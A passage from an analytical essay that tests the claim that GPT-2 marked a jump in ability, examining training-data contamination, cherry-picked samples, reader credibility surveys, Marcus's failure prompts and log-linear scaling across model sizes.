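- the training data contains no examples of the task.

OpenAI used "zero-shot" to mean that it had not trained GPT-2 on any data specific to the tests and had used the tests only as a final check. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use a much stricter definition, which requires that a model has seen no examples of the task at all. In earlier work on classification, the term sometimes meant recognising categories that were absent from training.

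| GPT-2's test | Further training? | Examples in the prompt? | Examples of the task in WebText? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | None | Earlier questions and answers from the same conversation | Very probably |
| Summarising | None | None | Very probably |
| Translation | None | Yes | Yes |
| Factual questions | None | Yes | Very probably |

So the translation and factual tests were zero-shot only in the sense that nobody trained the model further. Researchers would now call them few-shot, the term OpenAI used for such prompts when it presented GPT-3 in 2020.

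Examples in a prompt can make a large difference. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on translation from English into 44 languages. With a standard prompt and no examples, PaLM wrote in the right language 69% of the time. With five examples, it did so 99.9% of the time. Writing each language's name in that language ("Français:" instead of "French:") raised the 69% to 97%, so much of the benefit came from making clear what the tester wanted. Without its example pairs, GPT-2 would quite possibly have had translation scores below 5 and 11.5.

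Examples in the training data matter more for the argument about a jump. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to systems from 2023, on 16 classification datasets. They compared each model with a trivial rule that always picks the most common label. Models were far more likely to beat the rule on datasets released before their training text was collected. On tasks that could not have been in their training data, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. Difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, since models fine-tuned for each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones. Li and Flanigan did not test GPT-2, but their results make it risky to assume that a model can do a task without examples of it in its training data.

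### Translations that nobody planned

Translation is the best task for studying this question, because a program can find translated sentences in a large body of text and remove them. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data, which came from web pages, books, social media and other sources. About 1.4% of the passages contained text in two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. They found more than 30 million translated pairs, with some for each of the 44 languages, and concluded that "none of these languages is truly zero-shot".

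The pairs were also of good quality. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same system trained on as many from a standard translation dataset.

Briakou and colleagues measured the effect on language models by training smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. With no examples in the prompt, removing these passages cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model may be better at using weaker clues, such as similar words in related languages, or the few translations that the filter missed. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is much closer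 in size to the 1-billion-parameter model, whose score fell more.

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested whether a sentence and its translation need to be next to each other. They trained two models with 1.1 billion parameters on the same sentences. For one model, they put each Indonesian or Chinese sentence next to its English translation, and for the other, they shuffled the English sentences. These are the BLEU scores with no examples in the prompt:

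| Direction | Translations side by side | Same sentences, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 21.95 | 1.98 |
| Indonesian to English | 27.48 | 14.69 |
| English to Chinese | 12.08 | 1.01 |
| Chinese to English | 7.40 | 4.50 |

They ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their models also failed to translate in the reverse of the direction used in training, which suggests that they learned something narrower than a general correspondence between two languages.

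In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the models closest to GPT-2 in size, with 1.35 billion parameters, from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish. When they removed the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with direct translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. These documents typically came from thesis abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Documents that mix languages without translating, such as forum threads, were five times as common, but restoring those instead raised the score only to 12.4.

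When asked for German, the weakened models wrote it only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly left the text in English. When they did write German, they lost details, for example by turning "kids" into the word for "family". But their other abilities that span languages hardly changed. Scores fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one test of answering questions across languages and rose slightly on another. Some skills evidently develop from separate text in each language, while translation depends heavily on having translations in the training data.

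This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's account, which was that GPT-2 learned tasks from demonstrations scattered through its training text. The abstract of the GPT-2 paper describes systems that "learn to perform tasks from their naturally occurring demonstrations". The later experiments show that such demonstrations can have a large effect even when they make up less than 1% of the text. And a model that has seen some translated sentences still has to generalise to translate a new one.

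The experiments are evidence against a stronger claim, common outside OpenAI, that GPT-2 developed skills that were not demonstrated anywhere in its training data. They also suggest that such a model will be weakest at tasks that people seldom demonstrate online. It is unknown how much the small amount of translated French in its training data helped GPT-2. Testing this would have required retraining the model without that text, and Radford and colleagues did not report doing so.

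### Zero-shot scores after instruction training

In 2019, testing a model without further training measured what it had picked up from ordinary text. That changed when developers began instruction training, which trains a model on many tasks written as requests with good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such methods, describes how FLAN and T0, two early instruction-trained models, could answer types of question they had not been trained on. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. Testers could now ask a question directly, without examples or a cue like "TL;DR:".

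A tuned model has been trained on many examples of tasks, even if its prompt contains none. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) treats a direct comparison with untuned models as unfair for this reason. For instance, training on one task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another is likely to help with other tasks of the same sort.

Developers now also include instruction data in the first stage of training, so even a "base" model, supposedly not fine-tuned, may have been trained on examples of tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Index SLM Technical Report*, using a model with 1.9 billion parameters, not much larger than GPT-2. They continued training the same partly trained model in two ways that differed only in whether 7% of the data was instructions. With no examples in the prompt, the instruction data raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge,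 a set of school science questions, from 42.75% to 59.57%, and on the easier version from 61.61% to 78.86%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a passage, fell from 63.21% to 57.80%.

A gain of 17 points with no increase in size is large enough to distort comparisons between generations of models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models. For the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on similar questions, both gaps shrank to about half a point. They regard such practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but think comparisons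 should allow for it.

GPT-2 had no deliberate training of this kind. Comparing its scores with a recent model's "zero-shot" scores therefore makes GPT-2 look worse than it was and exaggerates how much of the later improvement came from size.

### Many tasks, mostly done badly

GPT-2's approach had other precursors besides MQAN, whose ten tasks made up a benchmark called decaNLP. In 2018 Trinh and Le used language models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Their program chose the reading to which the model assigned a higher probability. GPT-2 used the same method and raised the record from 63.7% to 70.7%, or about 19 more correct answers out of 273. Trinh and Le got their best results with training text chosen for its similarity to the test, whereas OpenAI built WebText without any particular task in mind.

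Radford and colleagues drew further inspiration from a 2018 model that Liu and colleagues had trained to write Wikipedia articles and that had also learned to translate names between languages. GPT's zero-shot tests had only required it to choose among options, such as "positive" or "negative", whereas GPT-2 had to write its own translations and summaries. This is harder and much closer to how people would want to use such a system.

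Success on several tasks supports OpenAI's explanation better than success on one, which could be an accident of the test. But the four results are not fully independent. In reading comprehension and summarising, the prompt contains the source text, so a program can score points by copying suitable words from it. Only translation and factual questions require information that the prompt does not supply, and GPT-2 did poorly on those except on its most confident answers.

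The factual questions are also the best candidate for a new kind of ability, since GPT-2 did better than the trivial method, while OpenAI's smallest 2019 model, which was the size of GPT, did not. But the smallest model had a little of the same ability. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly, so the smallest model must have got nearly 0.8% right.

Low scores do not count against the claim that a language model can learn tasks from raw text, because GPT-2 was compared with systems trained on those tasks. Radford and colleagues did not yet know how well it would do with similar training. The scores do limit what "performs many tasks" can mean in the argument for a jump. GPT-2 performed reading comprehension about as well as some trained systems, but its summaries were worse than the first three sentences of the article, and its translations into French were worse than those produced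 with a word list.

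## Realistic text as evidence of ability

GPT-2's poor summaries and translations did little to reduce the excitement about it, which came more from its prose than from its scores. Premise 2 of the argument for a jump is that this prose was realistic over a page or more. The premise leaves open how often GPT-2 wrote this well and what good prose shows about the program that wrote it.

We rarely ask the second question when a person wrote the text. *Dissociating language and thought* (2023) notes that we often treat other people's statements as "a window into their minds". Alan Turing relied on the same habit in his 1950 test of machine intelligence, in which a questioner converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The habit works well with people, because someone who writes fluently about a subject usually knows something about it. GPT-2 learned to write very differently,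 so the inference needs checking.

### The unicorn story

The story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes starts with two sentences by a human writer. GPT-2 wrote the other nine paragraphs. It named the animals Ovid's Unicorn and described how Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, climbs a peak with some companions, sees the herd and talks to the press. The article ends with the idea that only DNA can settle where the unicorns came from.

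The sample imitates science news very well. Pérez has the same name and profession throughout, and the quotations fall where a reporter would put them. The content is much worse, and the change from one horn to four is only the first contradiction. Pérez finds a valley with no other animals in it, then finds the herd there. The herd has only just been discovered, yet the discovery solves a mystery almost two centuries old. The unicorns may have originated when a human and a unicorn met, but as Constantin objected in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, that requires a unicorn to exist already.

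Radford and colleagues labelled the story as the best of ten samples. They used top-k sampling with k = 40, so GPT-2 chose each token from the 40 most probable. They added that GPT-2 can handle prompts as unusual as this one but generally writes worse in response to them.

For more ordinary prompts, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 seemed to write something reasonable about half the time when the subject appeared often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. On highly technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or say how many samples it had judged, so the figure is best treated as a rough impression.

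### The best of ten

Picking the best of several tries can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose each sample has a probability p of being convincing, and someone generates n of them and shows only the best. If the tries are independent, the chance that the displayed sample is convincing is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten tries, this gives:

| Chance that a single sample is convincing | Chance that the best of ten is convincing |
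|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

A model that usually fails can have an impressive showcase of selected samples, and a reader who sees only those samples could hardly tell whether it succeeds 30% or 50% of the time.

Choosing among prompts adds to the effect. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" because its staff had also chosen which samples to display, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". If a model succeeded only once in a hundred tries, a team that gave it 50 prompts, with ten tries each, could still expect about five convincing samples to publish. This is why Lowe wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried.

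Journalists also selected which outputs to publish. In December 2019 *The Economist* ran an interview with GPT-2 whose answers were coherent and sometimes funny. Marcus pointed out in *The Gradient* that the magazine had left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed.

Although the unicorn story was a selected sample, GPT-2 still had to write it, so it is good evidence that the model could produce a page of that quality. We can infer little from it about how often the model did so.

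Radford and colleagues also printed a set of unselected samples, which are a better guide to GPT-2's usual quality. They took five random held-out articles, gave the first 768 tokens of each to GPT-2 and to the smallest of the four models, and printed the next 256 tokens from both. GPT-2 kept to the subject and usually to the style, but some of its claims were false or implausible. In a history of Spain, it put the Battle of Poitiers in 1189. In an account of American Civil War soldiers, a man sentenced to death for desertion "remained on active duty", and a captain born in 1829 joined the army in 1836, at about age seven.

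The smallest model made similar mistakes, such as placing a Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC. It was also worse at staying on topic. Partway through the Civil War passage, it ended the article and began a news report from Moscow about Syria. But most of its sentences were grammatical. Five pairs are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that the larger model's advantage was in keeping a passage coherent, and that a much smaller model could already write fluent sentences.

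### What readers found credible

The best measurements of how ordinary readers responded to GPT-2's text come from the Cornell surveys by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the staged release, included their results.

In the first study, three sizes of the model continued a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraph or two. Each wrote 20 versions, and a person kept the three or four most readable. (Another note in the same document gives this as the best two or three of 25.) Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that of the real articles.

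In the second study, no person selected the stories. Each model generated 300 stories, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

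| Model | Average credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2) | 6.91 |

The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12, so the natural way to convert them to a 1-to-10 scale is to subtract 2. If the scores were converted this way, GPT-2's stories averaged just under 3 out of 4 on each question, and the 355-million-parameter model's averaged about 2.7. That model, the smallest of the three, did significantly worse than the other two. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, but 19 readers out of 200 gave GPT-2 full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

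These numbers are useful because nobody chose the stories, but the design has weaknesses. Kreps and McCain surveyed readers for one model after another instead of assigning people to models at random, and every story was generated from the same sentence. They also reported no score for a human-written story on the new scale, so an average of 6.91 may be close to what real journalism would get, or well below it.

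In their comments, one reader found a story credible because it "seemed very well researched", another because it "sounds like something Trump would let happen". Many could not follow a logical thread. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story. When readers noticed errors, they often explained them away and rated the story by how plausible it felt. Solaiman and colleagues argued from this that the scores differed so little between models because believability mattered more to readers than accuracy and varied less with model size.

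So a good credibility score shows that a story can pass as news with someone who has no reason to suspect a machine. That matters a great deal for propaganda. It is weak evidence that the story makes sense, because the reader may be supplying much of the sense. (One reader did complain that in the story the United States and North Korea had already fought two long nuclear wars.)

### Attention, length and the choice of words

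Asking people directly whether a machine wrote a passage is a stricter test. Solaiman and colleagues described two such experiments by other groups. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, paid workers recruited online did about as well as random guessing, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. Gehrmann and colleagues gave untrained people a tool that highlights how predictable each word is, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Both results depended heavily on who was reading and what help they had, so a finding that people cannot tell machine text from human writing partly reflects the readers' ability to detect it.

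A reader's attention matters as well as training. Constantin was interested in the unselected passage about Spanish history and found it "obviously absurd". The passage about the video game *Pac-Man* was boring and looked perfectly fine to Constantin, although it wrongly described the ghosts as firing projectiles. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". Inattention does not fully explain why people miss errors, because some of Constantin's acquaintances could find nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

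A longer text gives a reader more chances to find errors. A contradiction takes at least two statements, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of statements, from 10 pairs for five statements to 190 for twenty. Short texts can look human even when a trivial program wrote them. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, recalled a program from the mid-1990s that invented titles for scientific papers using only a table of which word tends to follow which. It produced titles such as "Simulating the Organization of Structures Defies Expectation", which she called embarrassingly plausible, but its prose became nonsense after several words. GPT-2 could stay coherent for paragraphs, which is a large improvement over word tables, but a one-sentence sample would not have shown it.

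The method of picking words, called decoding, also affects how realistic the text seems, even when the model stays the same. If a program draws from all 50,257 tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will sometimes choose a very unlikely one. If this happens with one word in a hundred, a passage of 20 words has an 18% chance of containing at least one such word, and a passage of 200 words has an 87% chance. Top-k sampling prevents this by drawing only from the k most likely tokens. Ippolito and colleagues found that people had significantly more trouble recognising top-k text as machine-generated than text drawn from the full vocabulary.

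Computers, unlike people, detect GPT-2's text more easily when it is sampled with k = 40. OpenAI built a simple detector that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. When half the passages were GPT-2's, it classified 74% correctly if GPT-2 had drawn from the full vocabulary, and 93% if it had used k = 40. This is probably because people notice a single bizarre word, while a program can measure the overall shortage of rare words.

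### Conversation and the ELIZA effect

In conversation, a judge can probe for weaknesses by asking questions, which a reader of a news story cannot do, so bluffing ought to be harder. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised, preregistered experiments in the form Turing proposed. Each judge chatted with another person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

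| System | How often participants took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Participants picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they picked the real person, and they could not reliably distinguish LLaMa from a real person.

In the bottom half of the table, GPT-4o did no better at passing for a person than ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitates a therapist by matching keywords. If someone mentions a wife, ELIZA asks about relationships. GPT-4o can translate, summarise and write computer programs, so seeming human is evidently different from being able to do things, and a program's manner can matter more in such tests than its knowledge. These results come from models six years newer than GPT-2, so they aren't evidence of what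 GPT-2 could do, but they are a reason not to read too much into how human its text seemed.

ELIZA also gave its name to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words suggest it. Marcus called GPT-2 a perfect example. Mitchell described feeling the effect herself. She gave the 774-million-parameter model the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it continued with a confident, articulate passage and two references, whose links led to real papers on unrelated subjects. She was unnerved by the "semblance of intention", as if someone had meant to persuade her. But she had run the program several times to get a passage that good, and near the end it included the statement that vaccines may not cause autism.

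Mitchell concluded that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever", meaning no internal picture of how objects and people behave. Marcus thought that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and simply had a larger database. The ELIZA effect cannot establish either claim, because it explains why readers overrate a program but not how much ability the program has. GPT-2 also did things a keyword matcher could not, such as setting a record on a test of ambiguous pronouns. Finding out what it lacked required asking it for something specific.

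### Marcus's prompts

Marcus tested GPT-2 by giving it unfinished sentences that have a clearly correct ending. One prompt put one cookie on each of four plates and asked for the total, which GPT-2 gave as 24. In another, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-2 wrote that the keys were in "a little tower in England". A third stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and GPT-2 continued that Peter had not known until that night that Susan was a ghost.

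His most informative prompts were about languages. GPT-2 wrote that someone who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek and that someone from Rome spoke Italian. With five less prominent places, it was right only once. It wrote that people from Mykonos spoke Creole and people from Hamburg spoke English. When he prompted it three times about a man from Delphi, in Greece, it gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Its answers were always names of languages, so even the wrong ones were at least the right type of answer, as were its errors about Montana and the Federal Reserve.

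Marcus also reported that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented in December 2019. He did not say there how people or a trivial method would score, so the number is hard to interpret on its own. The prompts are better evidence, but GPT-2 was built to continue a text as a web page might, and the prompts did not indicate that they were a test. Scott Alexander made this point about a prompt in which someone from Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent ... and GPT-2 wrote "Spanish". Marcus counted that as a failure, but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a plausible continuation. The failure with the 24 cookies is harder to explain this way.

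Marcus also used these failures to argue against John Locke's view that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns nearly everything from experience. He regarded GPT-2 as a test of that view, with plenty of data and computing power, and wrote that "so far it has failed". He also rejected a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus argued that Shakespeare's audience understood him when he compared someone to a summer's day, even though they may not have expected the comparison.

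That is a fair point about human understanding, since people understand many sentences they could not have predicted. But GPT-2's mistakes are not evidence against Sutskever's claim, which was about perfect prediction. A perfect predictor would give "four" a high probability after the sentence about the cookies, as long as people who write such sentences usually count correctly. GPT-2 was clearly far from perfect, and it was still improving on held-out text when Radford and colleagues stopped training it.

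### Grammar without understanding

One can accept most of what Marcus observed and still see GPT-2's fluency as evidence that grammar can be learned without being built in. Many linguists had argued that children can learn language only because they are born with some knowledge of grammar, such as the fact that sentences have a tree-like structure. By Marcus's account, GPT-2 has no built-in grammar, no list of nouns and verbs and no sentence trees, yet its sentences are almost always grammatical. By comparison, a well-known network built by Jeffrey Elman in the 1990s produced sentences like "woman smash plate".

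A blogger who had followed these debates since the early 2000s and had admired Marcus's earlier work saw two possibilities. Either GPT-2 has the abilities thought necessary for writing well, including the ability to build complex meanings from simpler parts, or writing well does not require them. The first would refute Marcus's claim that such networks cannot build meanings this way. The second would mean that a program can master much of what seems essential to language, including grammar, idiom and style, while knowing almost nothing about the world. The blogger thought either would be an important discovery and could not understand why specialists in language treated GPT-2 as irrelevant.

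The contradictions in the unicorn story strengthen this argument, because the worse GPT-2's grasp of the facts, the more surprising its grammar. But GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, far more than any child hears, so its success does not show that children learn the same way. The argument also supports the claim of a jump at GPT-2 only weakly, since the smallest 2019 model already wrote mostly grammatical sentences. It does show that fluency is an ability in its own right, and one that researchers had found very hard to build into a computer.

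### The same prompts on later models

Marcus's prompts became an informal test for newer systems. In 2022, in *My Bet*, Alexander tried 15 of them on what was then OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had failed nine of these, and the original GPT-3 had failed the other six in a 2020 article that Marcus co-wrote. A year later, the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported GPT-4's results on all 15.

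| Prompts | Newer GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 failed | 5 to 7 right, depending on strictness | 9 right |
| 6 that the original GPT-3 failed | 4.5 right | 6 right |

The newer GPT-3 correctly counted three trophies and four cookies and gave Greek as the language of people from Mykonos. It still failed to give the location of the keys until Alexander rephrased the prompt as a question.

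Some of this improvement would have appeared without any progress. GPT-2 had already failed these nine prompts, but its answers varied from one try to the next. If it gets about a fifth of such prompts right, as on Marcus's benchmark, running it again would produce about two correct answers. Selection can exaggerate a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. But five to seven correct answers is still well above two, and nine is even further above it.

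A more serious worry is that the prompts were famous by then. Marcus had warned against testing GPT models on well-known examples word for word, because they are probably in the training data. Alexander's post also printed correct answers beside many of the prompts. Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each prompt to check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's by hand, and found no sign that it had. In the GPT-4 test, a couple of reworded prompts got equally good answers. These checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the whole improvement, though a couple of rewordings is limited evidence about GPT-4.

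In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander also gave the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73%, while GPT-3 got 63%. Those percentages match scores of 11 and 9.5 out of 15, a difference of one and a half questions. He meant to show that a mind can make silly mistakes and still be on its way to reasoning. The comparison illustrates this possibility but provides little support for it, since it involved only one child and used prompts that people had chosen because earlier models failed them.

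### Limits of GPT-2 and limits of the method

Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of models of the world, had gone away. He offered to bet that he and his co-author, Ernest Davis, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

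In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus also complained that OpenAI and Google would not give him access to their systems. He and Davis had tested GPT-3 on only about 150 examples, through a stranger's account, and had published them all, which was better practice than publishing only the failures. But finding new failures in each new model cannot show that a method has reached its limit, since any imperfect system has some. Stronger evidence would be that models keep doing poorly on the same type of question as they grow, when tested with fresh examples each time. This did not happen with counting cookies, which later models did better.

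Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that GPT-2 could not reliably keep track of quantities, places and people. Marcus's prompts and the unselected samples support this well, and the performance of later models doesn't change it. The second is that training a network on large amounts of text cannot produce that ability. GPT-2 was weak evidence for this even in 2020, because it was a single system of one size. Alexander pointed to the improvement from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3 and asked why anyone should expect it to stop before human level. He did not claim to know that it would continue, and described his own view as close to 50–50.

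The later results refute the second claim for the kinds of question Marcus asked, if "training on text" includes everything developers now do. They are weaker evidence about next-word prediction alone. Marcus's reply refers to InstructGPT, which suggests that Alexander's newer GPT-3 had also had instruction training, so its gains may not have come from size. The original GPT-3 is a better test because it predates instruction training. Alexander wrote that it had already solved many of the problems Marcus found in GPT-2, but he gave no count.

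The success of later models also does not justify the more excited readings of GPT-2's text in 2019. Anyone who concluded from the unicorn story that GPT-2 could follow an argument or keep its facts straight was wrong about GPT-2, even if they were right about where such models were heading. Predicting that requires evidence about how abilities change from one model to the next, which no single sample can provide, however good.

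## Steady improvement with model size

For its 2019 models, OpenAI trained one design at four sizes on the same text and gave all four the same tests. Radford and colleagues reported that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". Premise 3 of the argument for a jump is based on this finding.

### Equal gains for equal ratios

The clearest series comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

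| Parameters | Perplexity | Natural logarithm of perplexity | Fall in the logarithm per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 37.50 | 3.62 | |
| 355 million | 26.37 | 3.27 | 0.23 |
| 774 million | 22.05 | 3.09 | 0.16 |
| 1,542 million | 17.48 | 2.86 | 0.23 |

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per word. This loss fell by 0.35 between the smallest model and the second smallest, which has 2.9 times as many parameters. That is about one and a half doublings, so the loss fell by 0.35 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 0.23 per doubling. Over the whole range, the average fall per doubling was 0.21, so each doubling cut perplexity by about 19% on average.

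"Log-linear" describes a relation of this form:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(number of parameters)

Here b is the gain from one doubling of model size. The points lie close to a straight line on a graph where every doubling takes up the same width. Even if the line stayed straight, each further gain of b would require a model twice as large, and repeating the whole improvement from the smallest model to GPT-2 would require one twelve times the size of GPT-2, with about 19 billion parameters.

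### How a smooth curve sets records

OpenAI's headline claim was that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. Counting the smaller models' records in the same way shows how the total rose to seven as the models grew. The count uses perplexity for LAMBADA and treats the Children's Book Test, in which a program picks a missing word from ten options, as one dataset.

| Parameters | Records beaten | Datasets added at this size |
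|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3 of 8 | LAMBADA, Children's Book Test, WikiText-2 |
| 355 million | 4 of 8 | text8 |
| 774 million | 6 of 8 | Penn Treebank, enwik8 |
| 1,542 million | 7 of 8 | WikiText-103 |

The smallest model, no larger than the 2018 GPT, already set three records. The second-largest set six, and GPT-2, the largest, added only one more, on WikiText-103. The previous record there was a perplexity of 18.3, and interpolating between the two largest models suggests that about 1.3 billion parameters were enough to match it. A model with 1.2 billion parameters would therefore have set six records instead of seven, despite being nearly as good as GPT-2.

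The number of records GPT-2 set can also understate its improvement with size. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, perplexity fell from 75.2 to 42.2 across the four model sizes, but the record was 21.8, so this improvement added nothing to the count. On Penn Treebank, the 355-million-parameter model missed the record by less than one point. The count depends partly on how good earlier results were on each benchmark.

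### Forecasting GPT-2 from the smaller models

In the 2021 debate, Ajeya Cotra gave more weight to a break in the relation between size and performance than to a break over time. A rough test for a break with size is to draw a straight line through OpenAI's results for the 124-million and 774-million-parameter models, with perplexity and size on logarithmic scales, and extend it to GPT-2's size. If GPT-2 was a break, its perplexity should be clearly below the line.

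| Dataset | Perplexity forecast by the line | GPT-2's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| WikiText-2 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| LAMBADA | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| One Billion Word | 36.6 | 42.2 |

GPT-2 beat the forecast only on WikiText-103, and by just 3%. It also fell slightly short on enwik8 and text8, which are scored per byte or character instead of by perplexity. The slowdown was most striking on LAMBADA, where log perplexity fell by 0.54, then 0.32, then 0.23 per doubling of model size, so most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes.

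Accuracy on the Children's Book Test was even less regular. On questions where the missing word is a common noun, the four models scored 87.65%, 92.35%, 93.45% and 93.30%, so GPT-2 did slightly worse than the model half its size. The drop amounts to three of the 2,000 questions, far too few to show that the larger model was worse, but a test does stop showing progress as scores near the maximum. On names of people and places, where there was more room to improve, accuracy rose at every step, from 83.4% to 89.05%.

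### What four points leave open

Four points provide only a weak check that the relation is a straight line. OpenAI also reported only one run per size. A second run of the same model from different random starting values would have given slightly different scores, so without repeats nobody can tell whether the dip from 0.23 to 0.16 on WikiText-103 is due to size or chance. OpenAI also tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, by hand for each model, and the chosen rate may have suited some models better than others.

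A larger problem for premise 3 is that computation increased along with model size. A model with twelve times as many parameters needs about twelve times as much computation to process the same text. The four results therefore fit two explanations equally well. Either larger models are better, or more computation is better and a larger model is one way to use it. Telling these apart requires training models of different sizes with the same amount of computation, by training small models for longer and large ones for less time.

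OpenAI trained all four models on WebText, so the trend could have been steeper or shallower with other data. All four were still improving when training stopped, so their scores partly depend on how long each was trained.

### From four points to a power law

Researchers already had reason to expect a smooth curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power of the amount of training data. Each doubling of the data therefore cut the error by about the same percentage. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper. Radford and colleagues found their own results much noisier across tasks than these, but thought similar trends continued past a billion parameters.

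A year after GPT-2, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the four points with a far larger set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on an extended version of WebText. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling removes 5% of whatever loss remains.

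GPT-2's results fit this law quite well. By Kaplan and colleagues' way of counting, the smallest and largest 2019 models have about 85 million and 1,475 million parameters. Their losses per word on WikiText-103 were 3.62 and 2.86, so

α ≈ ln(3.62 ÷ 2.86) ÷ ln(1,475 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.083

This exponent is rough because it comes from two models on one dataset, but it is close to the 0.076 estimated from many more models a year later. Neither estimate needed a special term for models above a billion parameters.

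A power law and a straight line fitted to the loss look almost the same over a twelvefold range of model sizes. Fitting the power law to the smaller models gives a WikiText-103 forecast of 18.7 instead of 18.1, and GPT-2 still falls short of the forecasts on the other six datasets. Over longer ranges the two differ greatly, because the straight line eventually gives a loss below zero, which is impossible.

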